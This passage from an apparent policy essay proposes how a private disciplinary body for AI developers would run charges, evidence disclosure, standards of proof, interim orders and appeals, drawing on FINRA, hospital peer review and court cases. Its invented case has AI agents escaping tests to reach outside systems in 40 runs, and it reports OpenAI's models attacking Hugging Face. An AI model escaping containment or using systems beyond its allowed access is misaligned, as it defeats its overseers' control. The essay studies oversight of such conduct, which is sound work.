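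In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court doubted that the risk of disclosure would make peer reviewers much less honest. Rosalie Tung had alleged discrimination after being refused tenure, and the university wouldn't hand over her colleagues' confidential reviews. The Court ordered it to do so, and suggested that some reviewers might respond to the risk of disclosure by backing up their criticisms with specific examples.

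INPO's worry about defensive behaviour has better support. A 2003 study by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, surgeons and hospitals there avoided sicker patients, who then did worse. An AI developer whose escape count appeared in a public league table could improve its score by giving its agents easier tests.

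A reasonable compromise is to keep routine learning separate from hearings. Engineers could tell the body about near misses in confidence, and it would publish the lessons without names. The case for secrecy is much weaker once enforcement staff bring a charge, because INPO advises plants and does not decide whether they broke a rule. The body must also prevent developers from hiding bad evidence by reporting it through the confidential channel. Medical privilege generally covers what reviewers said to each other and leaves the patient's chart available. The equivalent here would protect an engineer's frank account to the body, but not the run logs.

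The body could also publish findings that nobody may use as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Federal law already applies this rule to the National Transportation Safety Board's published reports on the causes of aircraft accidents. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI cases would address much of the developers' concern about liability while keeping the public informed.

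### Publishing the outcome

FINRA publishes its disciplinary complaints, decisions and settlements. Complaints come with a notice that they contain only allegations. FINRA may redact customers' confidential information or details that threaten someone's safety. For minor problems, it can send a private cautionary letter, which doesn't count as formal discipline.

The rules for US audit firms require more secrecy. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board finds weaknesses in a firm's quality controls, the law keeps that criticism private if the firm fixes them within a year. This gives firms a good reason to fix the weaknesses, but investors have to rely on their work in the meantime. The board's disciplinary cases also stay private by law while they are pending, unless the board has good cause to open a hearing and the parties consent. The board complained to Congress that this rewarded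 firms for dragging out their cases. While one firm fought its charges, it issued 29 more audit reports on public companies whose investors didn't know about the case.

Publicity also deters other companies. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers with penalties above a certain amount. Matthew Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff and found that nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better after a press release. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. AI developers could learn from a published decision exactly which conduct was a violation, though they would presumably hear about each other's cases anyway.

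An AI disciplinary body should publish every decision, including acquittals. If it published only convictions, nobody could tell whether the panel was lenient. Leaving out the developer's name would achieve little, because the body would have only about a dozen members and readers would soon guess which one it was. Private warnings are fine for small faults that a developer quickly corrects, as long as the body publishes how many it issues and counts them against a developer that repeats the fault.

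To judge the panel's work, the public needs to know:

- the rule and the specific allegation;
- who sat on the panel and what ties they had to the industry;
- what kinds of evidence the panel saw, and what it asked for but didn't get;
- what the verifier checked and could not check;
- each finding, with the reasons, the votes and any dissent;
- the penalty and how the panel chose it;
- what the panel left out of the published version, in general terms, and why.

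None of this requires disclosing a working exploit, a training method, a user's name or the identity of an informant. In the invented case, the panel could publish that agents reached a package server in 40 runs and explain why it counted that server as an outside system, but leave out the commands the agents used. If the decision relies on closed evidence, whoever hears the appeal should receive the full version.

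Some details are dangerous only for a while. Google's Project Zero, which finds security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to produce a fix before it publishes the details. A panel could release its decision at once and set a similar deadline for publishing the technical details, extending it only if the hearing officer agrees that the danger remains.

Warnings to people at risk should not wait for the hearing. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and Newsom's expert group wants to shorten that to 48 hours. A developer should have to meet the reporting deadline even if a panel is still deciding whether it broke a rule, and the state should issue its own public warning even if the industry body has already alerted its members.

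## The charge, the right to a lawyer and the standard of proof

Rules about who may see the evidence matter only if there is a hearing. A private body has no general duty to hold one, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restricts the government. If a private body suspended a developer's model without a hearing, the developer would have to challenge the suspension under antitrust law, a statute or the body's own rules.

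### Why a private body has to hear the accused

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the duty to tell the accused the charges and let him answer them came from antitrust law. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their telephone lines to two Texas firms run by Harold Silver. When he asked why, officials told him that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. The Court would not excuse the boycott, because nobody had told Silver the charges or let him respond.

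The Court's reasons apply to any private tribunal. Accusers who must explain a charge are less likely to bring one they can't support. The accused may be able to correct one-sided information. A court reviewing the decision later needs to know how the tribunal reached it. The Court refused to consider whether the exchange's secret reasons were good ones, because nobody can reliably work out afterwards how a fair hearing would have ended.

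Justice Stewart objected that a proven swindler could now collect triple damages from an exchange that had skipped the hearing. He also thought some cases might be too urgent for a hearing. The majority replied that the exchange already gave hearings to its own members and could hold them quickly. A lower court later addressed part of Stewart's first objection in *Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange*. It held that a man who claimed the exchange had forced his dismissal had no right to a hearing, because he knew the precise charges and had admitted them.

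The Supreme Court narrowed *Silver* in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice, reasons or a hearing. The Court held that this did not by itself break antitrust law. The shop first had to show that the cooperative had market power, or controlled something that shops needed to compete. Without that showing, a court would weigh the expulsion's good and bad effects on competition.

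SAFA, the planned industry standards body, could therefore leave out hearings without automatically breaking antitrust law. But if large customers refused to buy models without a SAFA certificate, developers would need one to compete, and a developer that lost its certificate without a hearing would have a much stronger antitrust case.

Congress removed this uncertainty for FINRA. Section 15A of the Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to bring specific charges, notify the accused, allow a defence and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state what the accused did, which rule the conduct broke and why it chose that penalty. A statute creating a disciplinary body for AI developers could copy these requirements almost word for word.

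### From complaint to written decision

A contested FINRA case goes through these stages:

1. An office separate from the enforcement staff decides whether they may file a complaint.
2. The complaint describes the conduct in reasonable detail and names the rule. The respondent has 25 days to answer and can ask for a hearing.
3. Within 21 days of the answer, the staff open their investigation file to the respondent. They may hold back internal memos and some confidential sources, but not important evidence that favours the respondent.
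4. The respondent can ask the hearing officer to make other members produce documents or testify.
5. At least ten days before the hearing, the two sides exchange exhibits and witness lists.
6. Witnesses testify under oath and both sides can question them, while a court reporter takes down the testimony. The hearing officer can admit evidence that a court would exclude.
7. The sides may file closing arguments in writing. The panel should issue a written decision within 60 days of the deadline for those arguments.

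The Health Care Quality Improvement Act contains a similar list for hospitals that want legal protection when they discipline a doctor. A hospital that leaves out an item can still argue that its procedure was fair in the circumstances.

| Right | FINRA | Hospital hearing under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The conduct and the rule; 25 days to answer | The reasons; at least 30 days to request a hearing and 30 days' notice of its date |
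| Documents | Most of the staff's investigation file | Not on the list |
| Witness list | Both sides | The hospital's witnesses only |
| Lawyer | Yes | A lawyer or anyone else the doctor chooses |
| Cross-examination | Yes | Yes |
| Record | Yes | Yes; the doctor can buy a copy |
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes, from both the panel and the hospital |

These lists mainly protect an accused person who knows less about the case than the accuser, as is often true of a stockbroker who can't see what customers told the investigators. In the invented case, the staff's file would consist mostly of logs the developer had supplied, so opening it would tell the developer little. Exchanging exhibits wouldn't help the staff much either, because each side lists only what it plans to use, and the developer would not plan to use a log that showed an escape.

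Both sides in an AI case should therefore disclose evidence. The rule in English civil courts would be suitable: each side normally discloses the documents that damage its own case as well as those that support it. The staff would hand over anything suggesting that the employee was mistaken, and the developer would hand over anything suggesting that the 40 escapes happened. A named executive should certify what the developer searched and what it left out.

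### What the 2026 review of FINRA recommended

Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, wrote the outside review of enforcement that FINRA (2026) published on 30 June. They held dozens of meetings, including with brokerages, defence lawyers and investor advocates, but relied on their own judgment and did not analyse case data. Their remit did not include hearings. The review is still useful because the great majority of cases against firms settle, and firms that settle go through only the procedure before the charge.

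Their 24 recommendations include:

- telling a firm in writing, when its case reaches the enforcement staff, which violations they suspect;
- explaining the evidence and legal theory before filing charges, letting the firm read all witness transcripts, and giving it at least 30 days to reply (securities lawyers call this the Wells process);
- letting a neutral official decide whether a demand for information goes too far;
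- keeping enforcement staff out of routine examinations;
- setting a time limit for bringing charges, generally five years.

FINRA currently has no fixed time limit for bringing cases. As Morgan Lewis' *Outside Experts Recommend Fundamental Changes to FINRA's Enforcement Program* (2026) explains, FINRA can bring an old case unless the delay makes the defence "inherently unfair". In 2000 the SEC found this unfairness in a New York Stock Exchange case that began about 14 years after the first misconduct and more than six years after the last.

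Most of this would suit an AI body, with some changes. Early notice is fair to the developer, but it should come after the body has copied the logs. The time limit should not run while a developer conceals a violation, because outsiders may have no way to learn of it except from the developer. Eckert and Paredes also argue that FINRA's staff should need good cause to demand documents after the Wells stage, and should never demand them just to prepare for a hearing. That restriction makes sense when the staff have already gathered what they need. But an AI developer could exploit it by holding back a technical defence until the hearing, so the staff should be able to demand the records behind any new defence.

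Eckert and Paredes want FINRA's chief executive to advise on individual cases before they are resolved, including on whether to bring charges. They accept that the chief executive, who sits on FINRA's board, might then have to step aside if the case reached the board on appeal. The same arrangement would be a mistake for an AI body. A body with a dozen members would be judging the companies that fund it, and their executives would soon be calling its chief executive about pending cases.

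### A charge needs a clear rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer can therefore be accused of breaking a rule that it wrote itself.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first prominent allegation. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

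In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy models with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The dispute was over a more specific requirement for large-scale internal use. Before the dispute, the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave much the same interpretation of that requirement as the Midas Project did, but qualified it with "probably".

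OpenAI denied any violation. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, it called its wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Citing indirect tests and its internal experts, OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy.

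Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the documents were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

A panel hearing this case would have to decide what the framework required, whether the model had long-range autonomy, and whether the safeguards were in place. OpenAI came close to conceding that they were not. It wrote that it was monitoring internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. The case would therefore depend on the first two questions. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model still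 making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, which is some evidence against its position.

No public ruling appears to have settled any of this. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and is hardly neutral, correctly observes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model's release.

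The problem goes beyond OpenAI. Gallagher describes xAI's rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50 per cent of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about major decisions, including whether to pause development. They write that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

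How a panel should treat an unclear rule depends on who wrote it. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote in his message accompanying the FINRA review that an ambiguous requirement may call for new guidance instead of punishment. That is fair when the body wrote the rule. If the developer wrote it, the panel should choose the reading that an informed outsider would have found most natural and, in a close case, decide against the developer. Otherwise a developer would benefit from writing vague promises and waiting until the day of release to explain them. Contract law treats the author of unclear terms similarly.

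Reading frameworks strictly may, however, lead developers to promise less. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy it, leaving its detailed safety policy voluntary. A strict reading therefore works only if someone else sets the minimum frameworks must contain. The body should also answer developers' questions before a release. A developer that asked whether a safeguard applied and followed the answer would be safe from punishment on that point, but one that didn't ask would risk being wrong.

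For the invented case, a good charge would state:

- the document, version and clause that the developer allegedly broke;
- the identifier and date of each of the 40 runs, and the system that the agent reached;
- why the staff consider that system an "outside system";
- when the developer should have reported each run;
- whether the staff allege that managers knew about the escapes, or only that better monitoring would have found them.

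Naming the document matters because a company may have several. OpenAI, for example, has a Preparedness Framework and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold close to the one in SB 53. The developer needs the last item on the list to know which defence to prepare. Evidence that the developer's alarms were broken would rebut a charge of knowing concealment but would help to prove a charge of poor monitoring.

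The staff should also avoid adding a vague charge of irresponsible conduct to every specific one. When a firm breaks a technical rule, FINRA routinely also charges it with violating FINRA's general standard of commercial honour. Eckert and Paredes would limit this practice because it can make an honest mistake look unethical and weakens the general charge for cases that deserve it.

### Who needs a lawyer

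FINRA respondents and doctors in hospital hearings may bring a lawyer at their own expense. English law has a test for when an internal hearing must allow a lawyer. In *R (G) v Governors of X School* (2011), a primary school accused a young music assistant of sexual misconduct with a 15-year-old boy on work experience. The school let him bring a colleague or a union representative to the disciplinary hearing, but not a solicitor. It dismissed him and reported him to a national authority that could bar him from working with children.

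He argued that he needed a lawyer at the school's hearing because its findings could end his career. The UK Supreme Court asked whether that hearing would have a substantial influence on the authority's later decision. It held by four votes to one, with Lord Kerr dissenting, that the hearing would not, because the authority would assess the evidence for itself.

A panel that can suspend a model decides the important question itself, so the developer has a strong claim to a lawyer under this test. An engineer's claim is less obvious, because the panel may have power to punish only companies. But other developers will read the decision, and if it names her as the person who hid 40 escapes, she may struggle to find work in the field. Anyone the panel might criticise by name should be able to bring a lawyer.

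The company's lawyer can't safely fill that role. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the protection for a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers can cover interviews with ordinary employees. But the protection belongs to the company, which can give it up without asking those employees. An engineer might tell the company's lawyer that she had ignored an alarm, and the company could then hand over her statement to show that she was at fault. She might also want to say that her manager told her not to report the runs, but a lawyer acting for both of them couldn't argue that.

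Employers often pay for an employee's separate lawyer. This is better than leaving the engineer without one, as long as the lawyer takes instructions only from her. The body should not press a developer to stop paying. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people, mostly former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because prosecutors had pressured the firm to cut off their legal fees. Witnesses who don't trust their employer to pay should be able to get a lawyer paid for by a fund that the body runs.

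The complaining employee also needs legal advice, especially before giving up anonymity. Developers can afford far more legal help. If a suspension would cost a developer $1 billion, it can justify spending up to $50 million on lawyers who reduce the chance of suspension by five percentage points. Few private bodies could match that in every case, and their staff may settle for too little when they can't.

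Many arbitrators give both sides the same number of hours to present evidence and question witnesses, which limits what the extra money can buy. Page limits do the same for written arguments. FINRA's rules let a panel make a disciplined firm pay the cost of the proceeding. An AI body could do the same, but it should never make an employee pay for a good-faith complaint that turned out to be wrong.

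### When lawyers commission the incident report

A developer whose agents escape will investigate quickly, and its report may be the best single account of what happened. If the developer's lawyers commission the report, the developer may claim that it is confidential legal work.

Capital One tried this after a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report went to the law firm and then to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

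Customers suing Capital One asked for the report. US law protects documents that a party prepares because of litigation, but in May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over. He found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if nobody had sued. A district judge upheld the order the next month.

An AI body could apply this reasoning by requiring a factual report after every serious incident. Because the developer would have to write the report whether or not it expected a hearing, it could hardly claim that the report existed because of litigation. Its lawyers could still write a separate, confidential memo on its chances of winning. Eckert and Paredes warn that investigators should do their own work rather than make a firm carry out a review led by its own lawyers.

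Privilege claims will still come up, and a hearing officer who is not deciding the case should settle them, so that the panel never reads a document it must ignore. A valid claim should not count against the developer the way missing logs can. Sharing privileged documents is also risky for developers, because most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows one to an investigator loses the privilege against everyone else, including people suing it. Congress has made an exception for documents that banks give to their regulators. It could do the same for documents given to an AI body, which would remove one good reason for developers to withhold them.

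### Do lawyers make hearings worse?

Involving lawyers can make a discussion of a technical fault adversarial. FINRA's reviewers observe that when enforcement staff join a routine examination, the firm may feel obliged to hire outside lawyers and treat the examination as a hostile case, even if no charge follows. A safety body needs an escape explained quickly, but an engineer who would have explained it in ten minutes may instead send a letter that admits nothing.

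The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985). A Civil War-era law barred veterans from paying a lawyer more than $10 for help with a benefits claim, which in practice kept lawyers out. The Court upheld the limit because Congress wanted the process to stay informal. Figures from the appeals board suggested that lawyers made little difference. Veterans with a lawyer won about 18 per cent of their appeals, those helped by veterans' groups about 16 or 17 per cent, and those with no help about 15 per cent.

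Those figures are weak evidence about AI cases, because few veterans had lawyers and the cases of those who did may have been unusual. No government lawyer opposed the veterans, and officials were supposed to help them make their case, whereas in a safety hearing enforcement staff argue that the developer broke the rules. Banning lawyers would also hurt an individual engineer more than a large developer. The developer could have its lawyers write every document in advance and send an experienced executive to speak, while the engineer would face the panel alone.

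The body can keep lawyers out of the early stages and still allow them at the hearing. Confidential reports of near misses would not need lawyers, and small breaches could end with a correction and a modest fine. At the hearing, engineers should answer technical questions themselves, and the chair should stop lawyers from answering for them.

### How sure the panel must be

The right standard of proof depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. As before, let *R* be the harm from wrongly finding a violation and *V* the harm from wrongly clearing the developer. If the panel thinks that the probability of a violation is *P*, finding one has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *R*, and clearing the developer has an expected cost of *P* × *V*. Finding a violation does less expected harm when

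*P* > *R* / (*R* + *V*)

| Harm from a wrong finding (*R*) | Harm from a wrong clearance (*V*) | Find a violation if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |

Suppose the panel is 60 per cent sure that the developer broke the rule. If a wrong finding is three times as harmful as a wrong clearance, the expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from finding a violation and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from clearing the developer, so the panel should clear it. If a wrong clearance is three times as harmful as a wrong finding, the expected harm is 0.4 from finding a violation and 1.8 from clearing the developer, so the panel should find a violation on the same evidence.

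Existing tribunals have chosen different standards:

| Tribunal | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| FINRA; US research misconduct cases | More likely than not |
| English tribunals for doctors and solicitors | More likely than not, since 2008 and 2019 |
| Anti-doping panels in sport | "Comfortable satisfaction", which is above more likely than not but below the criminal standard |
| Lawyer discipline in most US states; California's medical board | Clear and convincing evidence, which lawyers often put at about 75% |

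The English tribunals used to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. They gave it up largely to protect patients and clients, which amounts to giving *V* more weight in the formula. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed the SEC to bar a man from parts of the securities industry on the lower civil standard, even though the charge was fraud. Critics of the civil standard can fairly object that losing a career is a heavy penalty for someone with a 45 per cent chance of being innocent.

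A wrong finding does more harm when the penalty is heavier, so an AI body could use two standards of proof. It could find a violation, order extra tests and impose ordinary fines if a violation is more likely than not, but require clear and convincing evidence for permanent expulsion. Whichever standard it uses, the panel must apply it to the charge as a whole, not to each part separately. If the panel is 70 per cent sure that agents escaped and, independently, 70 per cent sure that managers would have known of any escape, it is only 49 per cent sure of knowing concealment, which does not meet even the lower standard.

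Someone who shares Thomas's worry that harm from AI could be irreversible might want a threshold of 25 per cent or lower. The formula gives a threshold that low if *V* is large enough, but the results would be hard to defend. In the earlier sampling example, there was still about a 27 per cent chance that the employee was right after a random sample of 500 logs came back clean. With a 25 per cent threshold, the panel would punish a developer that was probably innocent, despite the clean sample.

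A better way to protect the public is to keep the ordinary standard of proof and change what the staff have to prove. If the rule requires a developer to have evidence that a safeguard works before it releases a model, the staff need only show that the developer didn't have it, and the panel doesn't have to decide whether the safeguard would have failed.

The rules should also specify who has to prove that an exception applies. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could not show that the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust way to show that it didn't, so whichever side had to prove the point would probably have lost. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on a company claiming an exemption from securities registration. An AI developer should bear it too, because it chose to rely on the exception and can run the tests.

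## Orders before the decision, appeals and review by outsiders

A developer may replace the disputed model before the panel in a full hearing reaches a decision. FINRA filed its complaint against the brokerage Alpine Securities in 2019. The hearing panel found in March 2022 that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June. At that pace, OpenAI would release at least five new models during a case as long as Alpine's.

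Appeals can add years. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a second round over part of the case took another two. The group wants courts to curb FINRA and presumably chose an extreme example, but even the SEC's guideline allows eight to ten months to decide an appeal after the last written argument.

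A safety body needs some way to restrict a model while the case is going on, because suspending a model that nobody uses any more protects no one. By contrast, a late fine can still hurt a developer, and other developers can still learn what a rule means from a late decision.

### Restricting a model before the hearing ends

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in horse racing. In June 1976 a horse trained by John Barchi finished second in a harness race in New York, and a test then found a stimulant in its system. Barchi denied knowing about the drug, and two lie-detector tests supported him. A state official suspended his licence for 15 days. Barchi could ask for a hearing, but the law set no date for it, gave the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force meanwhile.

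In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court allowed New York to suspend Barchi before a hearing, because the drug test gave the state good reason for suspicion and it had a strong interest in honest racing. But he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards, and under New York's law he would probably have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

Under the Health Care Quality Improvement Act, a hospital may similarly suspend a doctor immediately if waiting could put someone's health in imminent danger, as long as it gives the doctor a hearing or other adequate procedure afterwards. It may also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days without a hearing while it investigates.

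FINRA normally holds a short hearing before it issues a temporary cease-and-desist order. With a senior officer's approval, its staff can request an order in cases such as fraud or misuse of customers' money, and a panel hears the request within 15 days. The staff must show that they are likely to win the main case and that the conduct will probably do significant harm before that case ends. The order must describe what the firm has to stop doing. Eckert and Paredes, whose review of FINRA recommended more procedure before charges, accept that urgent cases like these need exceptions.

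California's proposed shutdown power is broader. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's expert group recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", but the legislature still has to pass a law.

| Power | What justifies the order | When the accused gets a hearing |
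|---|---|---|
| New York's racing law in *Barchi* | A positive drug test | Afterwards, with no deadline, which made it unconstitutional |
| US medical peer review | Possible imminent danger to someone's health | Afterwards |
| FINRA's temporary order | Likely success in the main case and likely harm before it ends | Before the order, within 15 days of the request |
| California's proposal | A dangerous system and a developer that refuses to act | The reported recommendations do not specify |

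Waiting for the developer to refuse makes a shutdown a last resort, which is sensible. But if a developer says it has contained the system and officials disagree, somebody independent would have to settle the dispute within days.

A more restrictive order needs stronger evidence. Suppose that suspending an innocent developer's model costs $5 million a day, while leaving a dangerous one running does an average of $10 million of harm a day. By the formula for the standard of proof, a suspension does less expected harm than inaction if the probability of danger is above 5/15, or 33 per cent. Suppose the body could instead switch off only the model's access to outside networks, which would cost $500,000 a day and prevent four-fifths of the harm. The threshold for that order would be about 6 per cent. A full suspension would cost $4.5 million a day more than the narrow order and prevent another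 $2 million of harm, so the extra restriction would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 69 per cent.

A body that acted on every suspicion with a 6 per cent chance of being true would issue orders constantly, so it should at least require specific evidence from a log, a victim or a credible witness. The numbers are still a reason to try the narrow order first.

The order also has to fit the danger. In the invented case, the agents escaped during tests, so withdrawing the public model would cost the developer a great deal and might not prevent another escape. The body should instead order the developer to stop running such tests on machines that can reach outside systems.

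The order should expire after 14 days unless a hearing officer has heard both sides and renewed it, which gives the body a reason to hold the hearing promptly. The developer should be able to return at any time with evidence that it has fixed the fault, but should not be able to end the order by asking for delays.

A charge can harm a firm before anyone rules on it. *FINRA Under Fire*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of legal challenges to FINRA, describes a suit by the brokerages Boustead and Sutter. They allege that after FINRA published a complaint against them in January 2026, the firm that processed Sutter's trades dropped Sutter as a client. They also allege that FINRA had already told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share offerings that Boustead was handling. Customers could leave an accused AI developer just as quickly. The body should offer such a developer an early hearing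 date and should never privately ask customers to stay away.

### From the first panel to a federal court

A brokerage that loses before a FINRA panel can appeal three times. The first appeal goes to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), a FINRA committee with a majority of members from outside the industry. The NAC decides the case afresh (de novo), and FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council* explains that it may increase the penalty as well as reduce it. The NAC's decision is final within FINRA unless FINRA's board takes it up. The brokerage can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court.

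| Reviewer | Who may appeal | What it reviews | New evidence | The penalty meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | The respondent or the enforcement staff | Facts, law and penalty, afresh | With permission, if it is material and there was a good reason for not producing it earlier | On hold, except a permanent order to stop the conduct |
| SEC | Whoever FINRA penalised; the SEC can also step in itself | Facts and law on the record; it can reduce the penalty but not increase it | On similar conditions | Fines and suspensions are on hold; a bar on an individual normally is not |
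| Federal appeals court | Whoever the SEC's order harms, but not FINRA | Law, and whether substantial evidence supports the SEC's facts | The court can send the case back for it | In force unless the SEC or the court grants a stay |

Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judges would have reached a different one. In *Beyn v. SEC*, the Second Circuit used this test to uphold a finding that a brokerage's president had not responded properly to warnings in reports he received. An AI panel's finding that managers ignored an alarm would be equally hard to overturn in court, so the developer's last realistic chance to dispute the facts would come before the case reached court.

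FINRA publishes the NAC's decisions one by one but apparently no reversal rate, so it is hard to tell how often the reviewers disagree with a panel. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because firms mostly appeal the cases they think they can win.

Thomas proposes much the same route for AI, with the SRO's board in place of the NAC. He doesn't specify who may appeal, whether reviewers can take new evidence or whether the penalty is paused during an appeal. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring, and the supervising agency would mostly handle suspensions and large fines.

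That division is sensible, but four levels are too many for a dispute over extra testing, because the developer would have retired the model before the court ruled. Light penalties could take effect at once, with a single appeal that the reviewer must decide in, say, 30 days. Suspensions deserve fuller review. In the Cato Institute essay *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review, one designated federal court, and a rule on whether the model can stay in use with interim safeguards during the appeal. Such safeguards are often fairer than simply staying or enforcing the penalty.

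Thomas also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The supervising agency might therefore go easy on a developer the president likes and be harsh with one he dislikes. A court that reviews only for substantial evidence would catch the most biased decisions, but not a decision slanted on a close question of fact.

### Appeals that repeat the first panel's mistakes

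An appeal usually relies on the record from the first hearing. In an AI case, the respondent will have supplied most of that record, so a reviewer may be misled in the same way as the panel.

In the earlier example of shared evidence, one case in five had misleading records. Out of 1,000 cases, a panel of three gets about 262 wrong, 83 because it misreads sound records and 179 because the records are misleading. If an equally good second panel decides every case afresh on the same records, it corrects about 75 of the 83 misreadings but only 19 of the 179 errors caused by misleading records. It also overturns about as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so the total number of errors stays about the same.

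A better reviewer would help, as would a rule allowing it to reverse only for a clear mistake. But correcting the larger group of errors requires new evidence. FINRA's test for admitting such evidence is reasonable, since enforcement staff who never knew a log existed have a good reason for not producing it. But they may still not know about it during the appeal, so the reviewer should be able to send the verifier back, for instance to compare the developer's logs with a cloud provider's records that the first panel never saw. If hidden logs are found after the last appeal, the body should be able to reopen the case however much time has passed.

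### When only the respondent can appeal

FINRA's enforcement staff can ask the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC) to reverse an acquittal. If the NAC upholds the acquittal, nobody can appeal further, because the SEC reviews penalties and an acquitted firm has none. A federal appeals court also ruled in 2005 that FINRA's predecessor could not appeal when the SEC overturned its decisions, because it had acted as a lower tribunal. The customer who complained has no right to appeal at any stage.

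When only the accused can appeal, wrongful acquittals stand. They may also become more common, because panellists who dislike being reversed will learn that only a conviction can be overturned.

In Britain, a public body now called the Professional Standards Authority reviews the decisions of the health professions' tribunals and can challenge a decision in court if it does too little to protect the public. In a 2004 case about Giuseppe Ruscillo, a doctor cleared of serious professional misconduct by a tribunal, the Court of Appeal confirmed that this power covers acquittals. It also held that the court hearing the challenge can send the case back if the tribunal did not see important evidence.

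In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency can appeal when a federation clears an athlete. In 2018 a guard working for the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang smashed the container holding his blood sample with a hammer during a dispute over the testers' credentials. Swimming's international federation cleared him. The agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which heard the case afresh and banned him for eight years. A Swiss court then threw out that decision because Twitter posts by the panel's chairman raised doubts about his impartiality, and a new panel banned Sun for four years and three months.

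A developer can fairly object to facing the same charge twice, especially if a rival pays for the second attempt. An AI body could give the right of appeal to its enforcement staff and the supervising agency, who would have to file within about 60 days and show a serious error or important new evidence. The employee in the invented case, or the owner of a system that the agents reached, could ask the agency to appeal and get a written answer. Thomas's plan adds another safeguard by letting the agency bring its own case. The agency might hesitate after the SRO had publicly cleared the developer, and it would still need evidence that the SRO had missed.

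### How much power Congress can give a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to private people without keeping control over how they use it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working conditions for the rest of the industry. The Court particularly objected to letting people regulate their own competitors. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a government commission set them.

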